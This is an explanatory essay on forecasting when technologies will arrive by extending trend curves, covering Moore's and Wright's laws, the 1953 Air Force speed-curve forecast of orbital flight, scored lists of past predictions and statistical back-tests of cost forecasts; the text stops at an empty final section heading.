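# Forecasting when a technology will arrive from its trend, when the technical path is unknown

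## What is being forecast when a trend is extended

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost, or when people will have it. It became an organised discipline after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces, and companies took it up in the 1960s and 1970s. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) sorts the methods into four types: expert judgment, extrapolation, models, and scenarios or simulations. Extrapolation requires the least knowledge of engineering. A forecaster plots past measurements of some quantity (transistors on a chip, the price of a solar panel, the length of task an AI system can complete) against time, extends the curve, and reads off the date when it reaches a level that matters.

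Sometimes a forecaster can explain how engineers will achieve the predicted advance. Often nobody can, and the date then comes wholly or mostly from extending the trend. How useful such a date is depends on exactly what the forecaster has claimed.

### Exponential growth and the two trend laws

Most of the curves that forecasters extend are exponential, which means that the figure multiplies by a fixed factor in each equal stretch of time. The usual way to state its speed is the doubling time, the time the figure takes to double. If the figure is $P_0$ today and the doubling time is $D$ years, then after $t$ years it is

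$$P(t) = P_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

With a doubling time of two years, the figure grows 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty. On an ordinary graph such a curve looks flat for a long time and then goes almost straight up. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the figure by the same amount (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Exponential growth is a straight line on that scale, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. (The early part of an S-curve, which later flattens towards a ceiling, looks just as straight, as an overview on the forum LessWrong points out.) Turning the formula round gives the waiting time until the figure reaches a chosen level $P^*$:

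$$t^* = D \cdot \log_2(P^*/P_0)$$

The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. Researchers now use the name for any cost or performance figure that changes exponentially with time. For a unit cost $c$ that falls at a steady rate $m$, the law is $\log c_t = \log c_0 - mt$.

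The other standard law leaves time out. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer, found that the unit cost of aeroplanes fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the number ever built, doubled. If $z$ is cumulative production, Wright's law is

$$c = c_0 \cdot (z/z_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Each doubling of $z$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-\alpha}$. The learning rate is the percentage fall per doubling, which is $1 - 2^{-\alpha}$ in the notation of *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on investing in technologies that follow such curves. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) applies the law to performance, with speed or quality rising as a power of the number of units produced.

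Solar panels are an example of this arithmetic. Max Roser (2023), in Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, reports that between 1976 and 2019 the world's installed capacity rose from 0.3 to 578,553 megawatts, nearly 21 doublings, while the price fell from 106.09 dollars per watt to 0.377, a factor of about 280. That is an average fall of about 24% per doubling. Roser gives the learning rate as 20%, close to the average of several published studies, and an endnote derives 19.3% from the same end points. But the endnote mistakenly uses 0.31 for the exponent $\alpha$, which should be 0.39. The difference compounds over 21 doublings, so at a 20% learning rate the 2019 price would have been about one dollar per watt instead of 38 cents.

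Moore's and Wright's laws often give the same forecast. If cumulative production grows exponentially, so that $\log z$ rises by $r$ each year, Wright's law becomes $\log c_t = \log c_0 - \alpha r t$, which is Moore's law with $m = \alpha r$. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) credits the economist Devendra Sahal with noticing this in 1979, and finds that production does tend to follow a fairly smooth exponential. Past data therefore rarely distinguish the two laws. When Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested both on 62 technologies, Wright's law forecast costs best, with Moore's law close behind.

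Moore's law and Wright's law still suit different questions. Moore's law is convenient for forecasting what a solar panel will cost in 2035 if current trends continue. A government can use Wright's law to estimate what it would gain by subsidising panels, provided that production causes the fall in cost. The causation might run the other way, since cheaper goods sell more. Our World in Data cites one case where researchers could rule that out, American weapons production in the Second World War, because the war determined demand, not prices. Costs fell faster as production surged and more slowly once it shrank.

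Wright's law gives a technology's cost at a given level of cumulative production, so a dated forecast also requires a forecast of when production will reach that level. Lafond and colleagues used the true production figures when they tested the law on past data. This is a reasonable way to test it, but real forecasters don't know future production. A technology that nobody sells yet, such as a fusion power plant, has no cumulative production to plot. Many ordinary products follow neither law. The prices of bicycles, fridges and coal power plants, for example, have not fallen exponentially.

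### Pace, threshold and arrival

A forecaster who says "We will have it by 2040, because that is when the curve gets there" is making three separate claims. The first is that the measured figure will keep changing at its past rate. The second is that the forecaster has chosen the right level of that figure as the threshold. The third is that once the figure reaches the threshold, the technology will do in practice what the forecaster said it would.

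Imagine an implantable artificial kidney. The best prototype runs for 30 days before it clogs, and that figure has doubled every two years for the past decade. A forecaster judges that the device will be useful once it runs for 960 days. That is 32 times the present figure, or five doublings, so the forecast is that patients will be living with implanted kidneys in ten years. Each claim can fail while the other two hold:

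- Pace fails. Progress keeps to schedule for four years, up to 120 days, and then the doubling time stretches from two years to four. The last three doublings take twelve years where the forecaster allowed six. Surgeons do want 960 days and adopt the device at once, but in year 16.
- The threshold fails. The device reaches 960 days in year 10, exactly as forecast. But replacing a clogged one means major surgery, and surgeons refuse to implant anything that lasts less than 3,840 days. The curve gets there two doublings later and patients have their kidneys in year 14.
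- Arrival fails. The device reaches 960 days in year 10 and surgeons are satisfied. Regulators, factories and insurers then need eight more years. Or transplants from pigs have become routine in the meantime, and nobody bothers.

Threshold failures and arrival failures can look alike, since in both cases the curve reaches the line and nothing happens. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a further rise in the same figure would solve the problem. It would if surgeons were holding out for a longer-lasting device, but not if the device lacked a licence. A threshold can also be set too high. If patients on the waiting list turned out to be glad of 240 days, the kidney would arrive in year 6.

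In the waiting-time formula, the three errors have different effects. The doubling time $D$ multiplies the logarithm, so if the trend runs at half speed, the curve takes twice as long to reach the threshold. The threshold is inside the logarithm, so setting it too low by a factor of two makes the forecast only one doubling time too early, and a factor of a thousand makes it about ten too early. Ten doublings take twenty years if the doubling time is two years, but a little over three if it is four months, so the threshold can be less precise when the trend is very fast. A delay in arrival is added at the end, whatever the doubling time, so on a fast trend it can easily be longer than the time the curve takes.

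Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, often mix these claims together. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates technical capability from deployment, and deployment from the transformation of society. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to forecasters having different stages in mind. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that it cites, the median year was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The report takes the later date to require economic deployment as well as capability. However, the 69-year gap is a poor measure of how far deployment would lag behind capability, because changes of wording within a single definition can move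 the answers by ten to fifteen years.

### How much of the path is known

A technical path is a set of engineering steps, each known to be workable, that would extend the trend to the forecast level. Forecasters' ignorance of this path can be divided into three degrees.

At one end of the range, engineers know every step. The artificial kidney's designers have already shown in separate experiments that a new coating, a better pump and a finer filter each work, and the remaining step is to combine them. The trend curve then adds little beyond an estimate of how long that will take.

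Some forecasts fall in between and mark their gaps. Planners take targets from the curve, work out what would have to be true in each future year to meet them, and flag the requirements for which nobody has a solution, as the semiconductor industry did in its roadmaps. Such a forecast rests partly on engineering and partly on the belief that somebody will fill the gaps on time, but readers can see where the gaps are.

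Some forecasts extend the curve without considering how the technology will improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) scores AI models on a common scale of capability, finds that the best of them gain about 0.55 units a year, and extends that trend for three years to reach a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. The paper acknowledges that this method leaves out whatever drives the trend, so something could slow it, and AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up.

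These degrees apply more to a forecast of a given length than to a technology. The kidney's designers may know how to get from 30 days to 120, have two candidate ideas for reaching 480, and have none beyond that. A forecaster who extends their curve far enough will pass through all three conditions.

### Whether a missing path should lower confidence

One side in this dispute holds that a trend is no evidence about the future unless its cause is known. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the argument its classic form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out. A scientific law is universal, in that a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend is a single historical fact, such as a figure's rise over particular years. Astronomers can predict an eclipse because they have laws and can check that the conditions hold, in a solar system that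 is isolated and repeats itself. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it, and a forecaster who does not know those conditions cannot check them. Popper accepted that trends exist and are useful to watch, but denied that they can be the basis of a prediction. The National Research Council is milder, holding that extrapolation can work well but that forecasters must think about the forces behind the trend, because the forecast may fail if those forces change.

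Arithmetic supports Popper here. If a company that makes up one ten-thousandth of a country's economy kept growing at 15% a year while the economy grew at 3%, it would be the whole economy in about 84 years, which everyone knows won't happen. So "trends continue" cannot be a general rule, and anyone who extends a trend to a given year needs some reason to think it won't reach its limit before then.

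Popper also argued that no society can predict its own future knowledge. The physicist David Deutsch made the same point in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker, using the example of energy. A forecaster in 1900 could not have included nuclear power, because radioactivity had only just been discovered, and predicting the discovery of nuclear energy would have meant making it. This is a weaker objection to trend extrapolation than it seems, because someone who extends a curve predicts only how high the figure will be, not what the next discovery will be. Deutsch's argument shows that forecasters often won't know the technical path, which is if anything a reason not to require it of them. But without it, their only reason to expect the discovery on time is the past record.

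Others argue that forecasters who list obstacles overrate them. The essayist Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that critics treat a technology as if every step must succeed, when usually only one of several routes has to work. If the chances are independent, five necessary steps with a 70% chance each give a 17% chance of success, while five alternative routes with a 30% chance each give 83%. People who showed that no machine would fly like a bird were right, but balloons and propeller aircraft flew by other means. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once because any of them might fail. Vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, but transistors replaced them. Eric Drexler, who writes the newsletter AI Prospects, argues in *The Bypass Principle* that people give obstacles too much weight because existing obstacles are concrete and easy to see, while the ways around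 them are not.

Gwern allows two kinds of exception. A law of physics can rule out the goal whatever the method, or every method may depend on the same hard step. His example of the second is selecting human embryos over many generations in the laboratory, which requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. Probably only one procedure for this would work. Synthesising a genome from scratch has many possible procedures, and he bets on that approach. It also matters whether the alternatives are independent, because five routes that all need the same missing material are all blocked without it.

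Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) offers a rule for forecasting a trend when nobody understands the process behind it. He agrees that the best forecast comes from understanding what drives the trend, but without that understanding he would expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In the simplest version, a trend that is $a$ years old has a probability of $a/(a+s)$ of lasting another $s$ years. For AI progress, which he dates from 2019, that gives a 22% chance of a break within two years. For the ten-year-old kidney trend, it gives even odds of lasting the ten years that the forecast needs. Under this rule, not knowing the technical path lowers confidence more the further the forecaster extends the curve relative to its age. The rule assumes that the observer came upon the trend at a random moment in its life, which is doubtful because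 people tend to notice trends after an unusually good run.

Gwern's argument is also better at showing that a technology will come than at showing when. Even if a replacement for the vacuum tube is certain to arrive, it may come only after a long plateau, and the number of possible routes does not determine how long that plateau lasts. Gwern suggests extending a trend by twenty years and calls that span "in the grand scheme of things, a minor error of timing". It may be minor for someone deciding whether to invest in a technology at all, but for someone who wants an arrival date, a twenty-year error can be longer than the entire period being forecast.

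## Dated forecasts checked afterwards, from travel speed to the year 2000

A graph of travel speed offers possible evidence that a trend can give the right year before anybody knows the technical path. According to G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, research officers in the US Air Force extended that graph in 1953 and predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity, about 17,500 miles per hour, late in 1957. Sputnik reached it on 4 October 1957. Stine published the story in 1961, in an essay that also extended the curve another twenty years, to a speed close to infinity.

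### The Air Force's speed curve

Stine's *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* builds the graph from a list of records. People walk at 4 mph and run at 10, and by 2000 BC a horse and rider could reach 30. The list gives ships 40 mph by 1800, and trains 10 mph in 1830 and 128 in 1905. Aeroplanes began at 30 mph in 1903, passed the speed of sound in 1947 and reached twice that speed in the early 1950s. Each kind of vehicle got faster quickly and then levelled off near its practical limit, but a new kind always took over, so the combined curve kept getting steeper. Extending that curve therefore assumes that another kind of vehicle will arrive in time. Some of the data were poor (no ship of 1800 came near 40 mph), though the recent points mattered most for a forecast four years ahead.

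According to Stine, the officers worked at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and drew the curve to convince people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should act. They forecast orbital velocity for late 1957 and escape velocity, the roughly 25,000 mph a craft needs to leave Earth for good, shortly afterwards. Sputnik orbited at 18,000 mph, according to Air Force Magazine (2007), and the Soviet probe Luna 1 reached escape velocity in January 1959.

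Experts who gave dates after Sputnik, with a satellite already overhead, did much worse. An editor's headnote to Stine's essay collects several of their forecasts:

| Forecast | First person in space | Space station | People at the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. M. Levitt, planetarium director, soon after Sputnik | 1968 | 1980 | about 2000 |
| Stine, at about the same time | 1967 | 1970 | – |
| *Look* magazine's pooled scientific opinion, start of 1958 | 1970–80 | – | 1990s |
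| *Look* again, January 1960 | by end of 1961 | 1970 | 1967–69 |
| What happened | April 1961 | 1971 | 1968 (orbit), 1969 (landing) |

Within two years, the forecasts of *Look*'s experts went from decades off to almost exactly right. By January 1960 the United States had a crewed space programme, so the experts could base their forecasts on its plans. Although Stine trusted trend curves, his forecast date for the first astronaut was six years too late.

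### What engineers already knew in 1953

Orbital flight is a poor example of an unknown technical path. In May 1946 RAND, then a new research group working for the Air Force, produced *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship*, a report cited in NASA's history. A second RAND report, quoted in *Origins of the USAF Space Program 1945-1956*, described in February 1947 the consternation Americans would feel if another nation put up a satellite first. According to *Origins of the USAF Space Program*, the United States had the technical competence for a realistic space programme by 1946. Boosters would have been troublesome before 1952, but probably no harder than the first supersonic aircraft. Hall's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy* describes a March 1948 review that accepted that a satellite was clearly feasible but found no use that would justify the cost. Salter (1952),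 in *Engineering Techniques in Relation to Human Travel at Upper Altitudes*, gave the speeds needed for a stable orbit.

A two-stage rocket had already reached about 5,000 mph in 1949. Orbit required three and a half times that speed, and engineers knew they could reach it with bigger rockets and more stages. They still had to build the booster and guide it.

The date of the first satellite depended on decisions that governments had yet to take. *Origins of the USAF Space Program* argues that the United States could have launched one at any time between 1946 and 1956, and blames the delay on unambitious national goals and thin budgets. Late in 1954 the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, told reporters he wouldn't care if the Soviets got there first. NASA's *Vanguard* recounts that the White House announced plans for an American satellite only in July 1955, as part of the International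 Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a Soviet intercontinental missile. Nobody could have predicted the missile programme or the research calendar from a list of speed records. Military rivalry had been pushing speeds up for decades, and the curve arguably captured that. This is a fair reason to expect orbit in the 1950s or 1960s, but hardly in the last months of 1957, so the forecast's precision looks like luck.

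It is also uncertain whether the officers made the forecast. Stine appears to be the only source, and he was writing more than three years after Sputnik. He could have heard about it from William O. Davis, a former head of the research office with whom he worked closely. Komons (1966), in *Science and the Air Force*, a history of that office, describes Davis campaigning for a satellite in the mid-1950s while his superiors showed no interest, so somebody there had a motive to draw such a chart. Yet Komons's chapter on the office's space work mentions neither a speed curve nor a forecast for 1957. Davis and his colleagues got Project Far Side instead of a satellite. It fired rockets from high-altitude balloons. If the chart existed, it failed to persuade the people it was meant for. Nobody knows how many other charts the officers drew, or how accurate those were.

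### Near-infinite speed by 1982

Stine found that speed still bent upwards on a logarithmic scale, so it was growing faster than exponentially. He then plotted it against a reversed logarithmic scale of time, which stretches out the years as they approach an end date, and reported that it bent upwards even there. The simplest curve that outruns every exponential in this way is

$$v(t) = \frac{C}{T - t}$$

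where $C$ is a constant and $T$ is a fixed future date. Each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the time that remains, and the speed becomes infinite at $T$. Stine put that date at 1982 and worried that he was being too conservative. But anyone who fits a curve of this kind will get a date for infinity, whatever the data are about, because the formula contains one.

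Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would reach such a speed. The trouble with a trend curve, he wrote, is that "it doesn't tell you how it is going to happen". He concluded that a major scientific breakthrough must be only a few years away. In his defence, he said that scientists in 1930 had expected no controlled nuclear reaction before 2000, and that it came about ten years after their forecast. From other curves he predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. He also thought computers might match the brain's circuits, which he put at four billion, by 1970. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, credits Stine with foreseeing the exponential growth of computing, but points out that human-level AI did not exist in 1970 or in 1996.

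The novelist and critic Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, objected that the speed curve joined four or five unrelated histories as if they were one process. He also calculated the energy needed to come close to the infinite speed Stine forecast. Nothing material can travel faster than light, so the closest a ship could come is just below light speed, say 99.99% of it. Broderick put the energy of a 100-ton ship at that speed at more than 220 million megatons of TNT. The standard formula gives about 150 million, which is still roughly a thousand years of the world's present energy use. Stine's only source for that energy was the energy curve, another extrapolation with no technical path. When Broderick asked him about these forecasts in the 1990s, Stine replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

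### Where the speed records stopped

In April 1961, just before Stine's essay appeared, Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at about 25 times the speed of the first supersonic flight fourteen years earlier. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,791 mph on their way home from the Moon. Nobody has gone more than marginally faster in the 57 years since. The Earth's gravity brings any crew returning from the Moon to about that speed.

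The speed of light had nothing to do with this. Light is about 27,000 times as fast as Apollo 10 was, so the trend stopped almost fifteen doublings short of the absolute limit. Cost is a better explanation. A rocket's gain in speed is

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln(m_0/m_1)$$

where $v_e$ is the speed of its exhaust, $m_0$ its mass before it burns its fuel and $m_1$ its mass afterwards. Good chemical engines have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, and Apollo 10 was travelling at 11. Doubling its speed would take another 11, which multiplies the starting mass by $e^{11/4.5}$, or about 12. The Saturn V that launched it weighed some 3,000 tonnes, so its successor would have weighed about 35,000. The doubling after that would have multiplied the mass by more than 130 again.

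Nobody had much reason to pay for faster crewed travel. Governments wanted speed to reach orbit and then the Moon, and after the last Apollo flight in 1972 they kept their astronauts in low orbit, where 17,500 mph is enough, for more than fifty years. Uncrewed craft kept getting faster. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached 430,000 mph in December 2024, mostly by falling towards the Sun. The top speed had doubled about four times since Luna 1, or once every sixteen years, so a forecaster who plotted only uncrewed craft would have seen the trend slow but not stop.

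Aircraft records stopped at about the same time. The rocket-powered X-15 flew at 4,520 mph in October 1967, and an SR-71 spy plane set the jet record of 2,193 mph in July 1976. Both records still stand. Air friction heats a fast aircraft so much that builders had to use titanium and nickel alloys. Meanwhile, satellites and missiles took over much of the work for which air forces had wanted the speed. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel, and governments would not let it fly at supersonic speed over land because of its sonic boom. Today's airliners cruise at about the speed of the jets of 1960.

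The economist Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, found the same in other fields. Someone who projected the past pace of change forward from 1966 would have expected far more progress in transport, new materials and medicines than happened. Electronics was the only field where they would have expected too little.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kay had in mind *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had founded the Hudson Institute. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the experts worked independently on a five-point scale, from 1 for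 a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for "What were they thinking?". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best grades went to cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. Human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence did worst.

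Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that these things were very likely. Muehlhauser concludes that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to happen, after considering whether they meant something weaker. Their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means 17% to 83%. If they thought every item on the main list was likelier than those, they gave each a chance above 83%. They were much more overconfident than untrained people answering general knowledge questions, who are usually right 70 to 80% of the time when they claim 90% confidence.

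About 80% of the computing and communication forecasts were correct, against less than about 50% in each of the other eight fields. Albright attributes this to steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in computers and communications, which anyone could see in 1967, and he advises forecasters to look for such trends elsewhere. This is the best evidence in the scored lists that a capability trend helps, but the explanation was made after the fact and rests mostly on one field. Aerospace also had a strong capability trend in 1967, yet Albright's Bell Labs summary names it among the fields where half or fewer of the forecasts came true. One difference is that computing got cheaper as it improved, whereas each gain in speed in aerospace cost more than the last.

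Some of the successful forecasts were also easy to make. By 1967 IBM had sold thousands of its System/360 computers, so widespread business use was a safe prediction. Muehlhauser notes that nobody polled other experts at the time on the same 100 items, so the 45% has no baseline. Who does the grading may also matter. The futurist behind the blog Hinesight noticed that he and his colleagues had scored 67% on their own forecasts and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his, while Albright's outside panel judged fewer than half of the 100 forecasts correct.

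An older study, Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), found a similar overall rate. Fewer than half of the predictions by Americans that it checked had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did barely better than anyone else, and predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

### Whether and when

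Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that only two of the nine forecast attributes they tested had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. These were the method and the lead time (the number of years between making the forecast and the date it names). Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on judgement. But experts' forecasts had the highest share of events that happened at all, so they concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods at predicting when. Events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later. Carie Mullins, a co-author, had reported much the same in a 2012 study for the US Defense Department, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting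 Technology* (2026).

The result seems to favour trend extrapolation for forecasting dates. However, a forecaster can fit a curve only where past improvements have been measured, while an expert can give an opinion on a technology with no such record, such as human hibernation. The two groups were probably not forecasting equally hard things, which may explain the gap between them as much as their methods do.

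Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the forecast year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38% of forecasts with lead times up to ten years succeeded, and 14% of longer ones. The 1953 speed forecast would have succeeded easily. The study removed forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so it would have excluded Stine's date of 1982.

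Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, judged forecasts with longer lead times much more favourably. They took 81 forecasts of military technology, nearly all for the year 2020, from five sources of the 1990s, including an adventure novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), making 637 assessments. Kott and Perconti rate the overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects such as weapons and armour, which fits Albright's finding that forecasts did best in computing.

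The contrast with the 14% comes largely from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if by 2020 any technologically advanced country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or even an experimental unit in use. Early successes counted in full, and the technology didn't have to be widely adopted. One of their sample statements, from a book published in 2000, is that a tank munition will be laser-guided. Soviet tanks were already firing missiles steered by a laser beam in the 1980s, so on a plain reading the forecast was true before its author made it. Kott and Perconti had good reason for the lenient rule, since armies often wait for a war before they buy a new weapon, but it measures only whether a technology exists, not when it arrives.

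To make the forecasts gradable, they also left out publications that gave no clear date and statements as vague as "growing role of information". Where an author had written that something was possible if research went well, they changed it to a flat statement that it would exist. Graders still had to guess what some authors meant, and sometimes disagreed. Any such study includes only forecasts that somebody thought worth publishing and keeping, and that were clear enough to grade.

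None of these scores directly shows how well a trend predicts arrival when the technical path is unknown. Albright sorted forecasts by field, as did Kott and Perconti, while Fye and colleagues found differences by method and lead time. Testing a trend without its path would require knowing what engineers could already do when each forecast was made, as RAND's reports show for the satellite. Running a fixed formula over past data does not supply that information either, but it prevents vague wording and lets a researcher score every forecast the formula makes, including those nobody would have remembered.

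## Back-tests across many technologies

A back-test applies a forecasting rule to the data available up to some past year and compares its forecasts with what happened later. Suppose a researcher has a product's price for each of 31 years, and the rule needs six prices to start. The researcher can forecast years 7 to 31 from year 6, years 8 to 31 from year 7, and so on, which gives 325 forecasts from one price history.

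Most of the large back-tests of technology trends come from a group around the complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer, first at the Santa Fe Institute and later at Oxford. These studies rely mainly on the Performance Curve Database, a collection of yearly figures that Béla Nagy and others assembled from articles, government reports and market research. They nearly always forecast the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a transistor, a kilogram of plastic or a watt of solar capacity. They measure errors in logarithms, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as the same size of error as a forecast of half.

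### Six laws on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. For every possible starting year, they fitted each law to the earlier data by ordinary regression and forecast all the later years.

| Law | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
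| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | This year's production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

The Nordhaus law, which combines time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so a regression can hardly separate their effects, and a small change in the data can greatly alter how much it attributes to each. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a rule will forecast well.

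The remaining five laws produced 37,745 errors in total. The square root of a typical error started at 0.16 to 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. The paper's graphs use base-10 logarithms, so a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Part of the error at short horizons arises because the regression line passes through the middle of the data, and the latest price may already be some way off it.

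Forecast accuracy depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the law used. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. The comparison put Moore's law at a disadvantage, because the researchers used the true production figures for the forecast years in the laws that depend on production, but only the date in Moore's law.

### Log cost as a random walk

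Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, replaced the regression line with a random walk. The forecaster treats a rise above the trend as permanent and continues the trend from the new price, instead of assuming that the price will tend to fall back to the line. The random walk did better on average, especially over short horizons, and it is simple enough to give a formula for the size of the error.

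Let $y_t$ be the natural logarithm of cost in year $t$. The model is

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative when the cost is falling. The random shock $n_t$ has an average of zero and a standard deviation of $K$, and each year's shock is independent of the others. After $\tau$ more years, the log cost is

$$y_{t+\tau} = y_t + \tau\mu + (n_{t+1} + n_{t+2} + \dots + n_{t+\tau})$$

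The forecaster does not know $\mu$ and estimates it from the last $m$ yearly changes. In their average the intermediate years cancel, which leaves only the two end points:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

The forecast continues from the latest cost at that rate, so $\hat y_{t+\tau} = y_t + \hat\mu\tau$. Subtracting it from the true value gives the error:

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + (n_{t+1} + n_{t+2} + \dots + n_{t+\tau})$$

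So a forecast can miss because the forecaster has the wrong slope, or because of shocks that have not happened yet. There are $\tau$ future shocks, each with variance $K^2$, which makes $\tau K^2$ in total. The estimated slope is an average of $m$ changes, so its variance is $K^2/m$. The error multiplies it by $\tau$, which multiplies the variance by $\tau^2$. The slope error depends only on past shocks, so it is independent of the future ones and the variances add:

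$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Over short horizons, most of the error comes from future shocks. The two parts are equal when $\tau = m$, and beyond that, when the forecaster is looking further ahead than the record goes back, the wrong slope matters more. (The forecaster has to estimate $K$ as well. This adds about 12% to the expected squared error, measured against the estimated noise, when $m$ is 20, and doubles it when $m$ is 5.)

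The formula uses only the latest cost, the drift, the noise, the length of the record and the forecast horizon, none of which describes how the technology works. The forecast is therefore the same whether engineers have already planned the next ten years of improvements or have no idea how to achieve them. The model also assumes that the drift never changes, so it cannot represent a trend that ends. Any breaks in the data's trends would appear only as larger errors in the back-test.

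### From an error in cost to an error in date

Take a technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year, or roughly 10%, with yearly noise of 0.15. These are Farmer and Lafond's estimates for solar modules. A forecaster has 20 years of data and looks 10 years ahead. Then

$$0.15 \times \sqrt{10 + \frac{10^2}{20}} = 0.15 \times \sqrt{15} \approx 0.58$$

The central forecast is that the cost will fall to 37% of today's level. One standard deviation either way gives a range from 21% to 66%.

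Now suppose that the forecaster cares about the date instead, because the product will become competitive when it reaches that 37%. If the cost in year 10 is 0.58 too high in logarithms, and it falls by 0.10 a year, it will get there about six years late. In general, the error in years is about the error in log cost divided by the drift:

$$\frac{K}{|\mu|}\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

Six years is only a first approximation, because the range of dates is lopsided. A cost that falls more slowly than expected can take many extra years to reach the threshold. Under the same assumptions, there is a 16% chance that the cost is below the threshold in year 6, and the chance does not reach 84% until about year 19. So a forecast of "ten years" means a range from four years early to nine years late, and the actual date will fall outside that range about one time in three.

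The error in date depends on the ratio of noise to drift, which is quite different from how hard a cost is to predict. This table applies the formula to four technologies with the drift and noise that Farmer and Lafond estimated, again for 20 years of data and a 10-year forecast:

| Technology | Drift per year | Noise | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | Factor of 2.5 | 2 years |
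| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | Factor of 25 | 4 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | Factor of 1.8 | 6 years |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | Factor of 1.4 | 15 years |

Aluminium has the most accurate cost forecasts but the least accurate date forecasts. Its price changes so slowly that a cost forecast is never far wrong, but the price also takes decades to reach any significant threshold. A forecast of DNA sequencing cost can easily be wrong by a factor of 25, but the cost falls so fast that this error shifts the predicted date by only four years.

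Across all their technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that faster improvement came with more noise. On average, the noise was about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly improvement, a relationship they had no theory to predict. This relationship implies that, for the same record and horizon, the typical error in the forecast date is roughly three to four years for any technology that improves by 10% a year or more. Solar modules were noisier than average for their rate of improvement.

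### How the formula did

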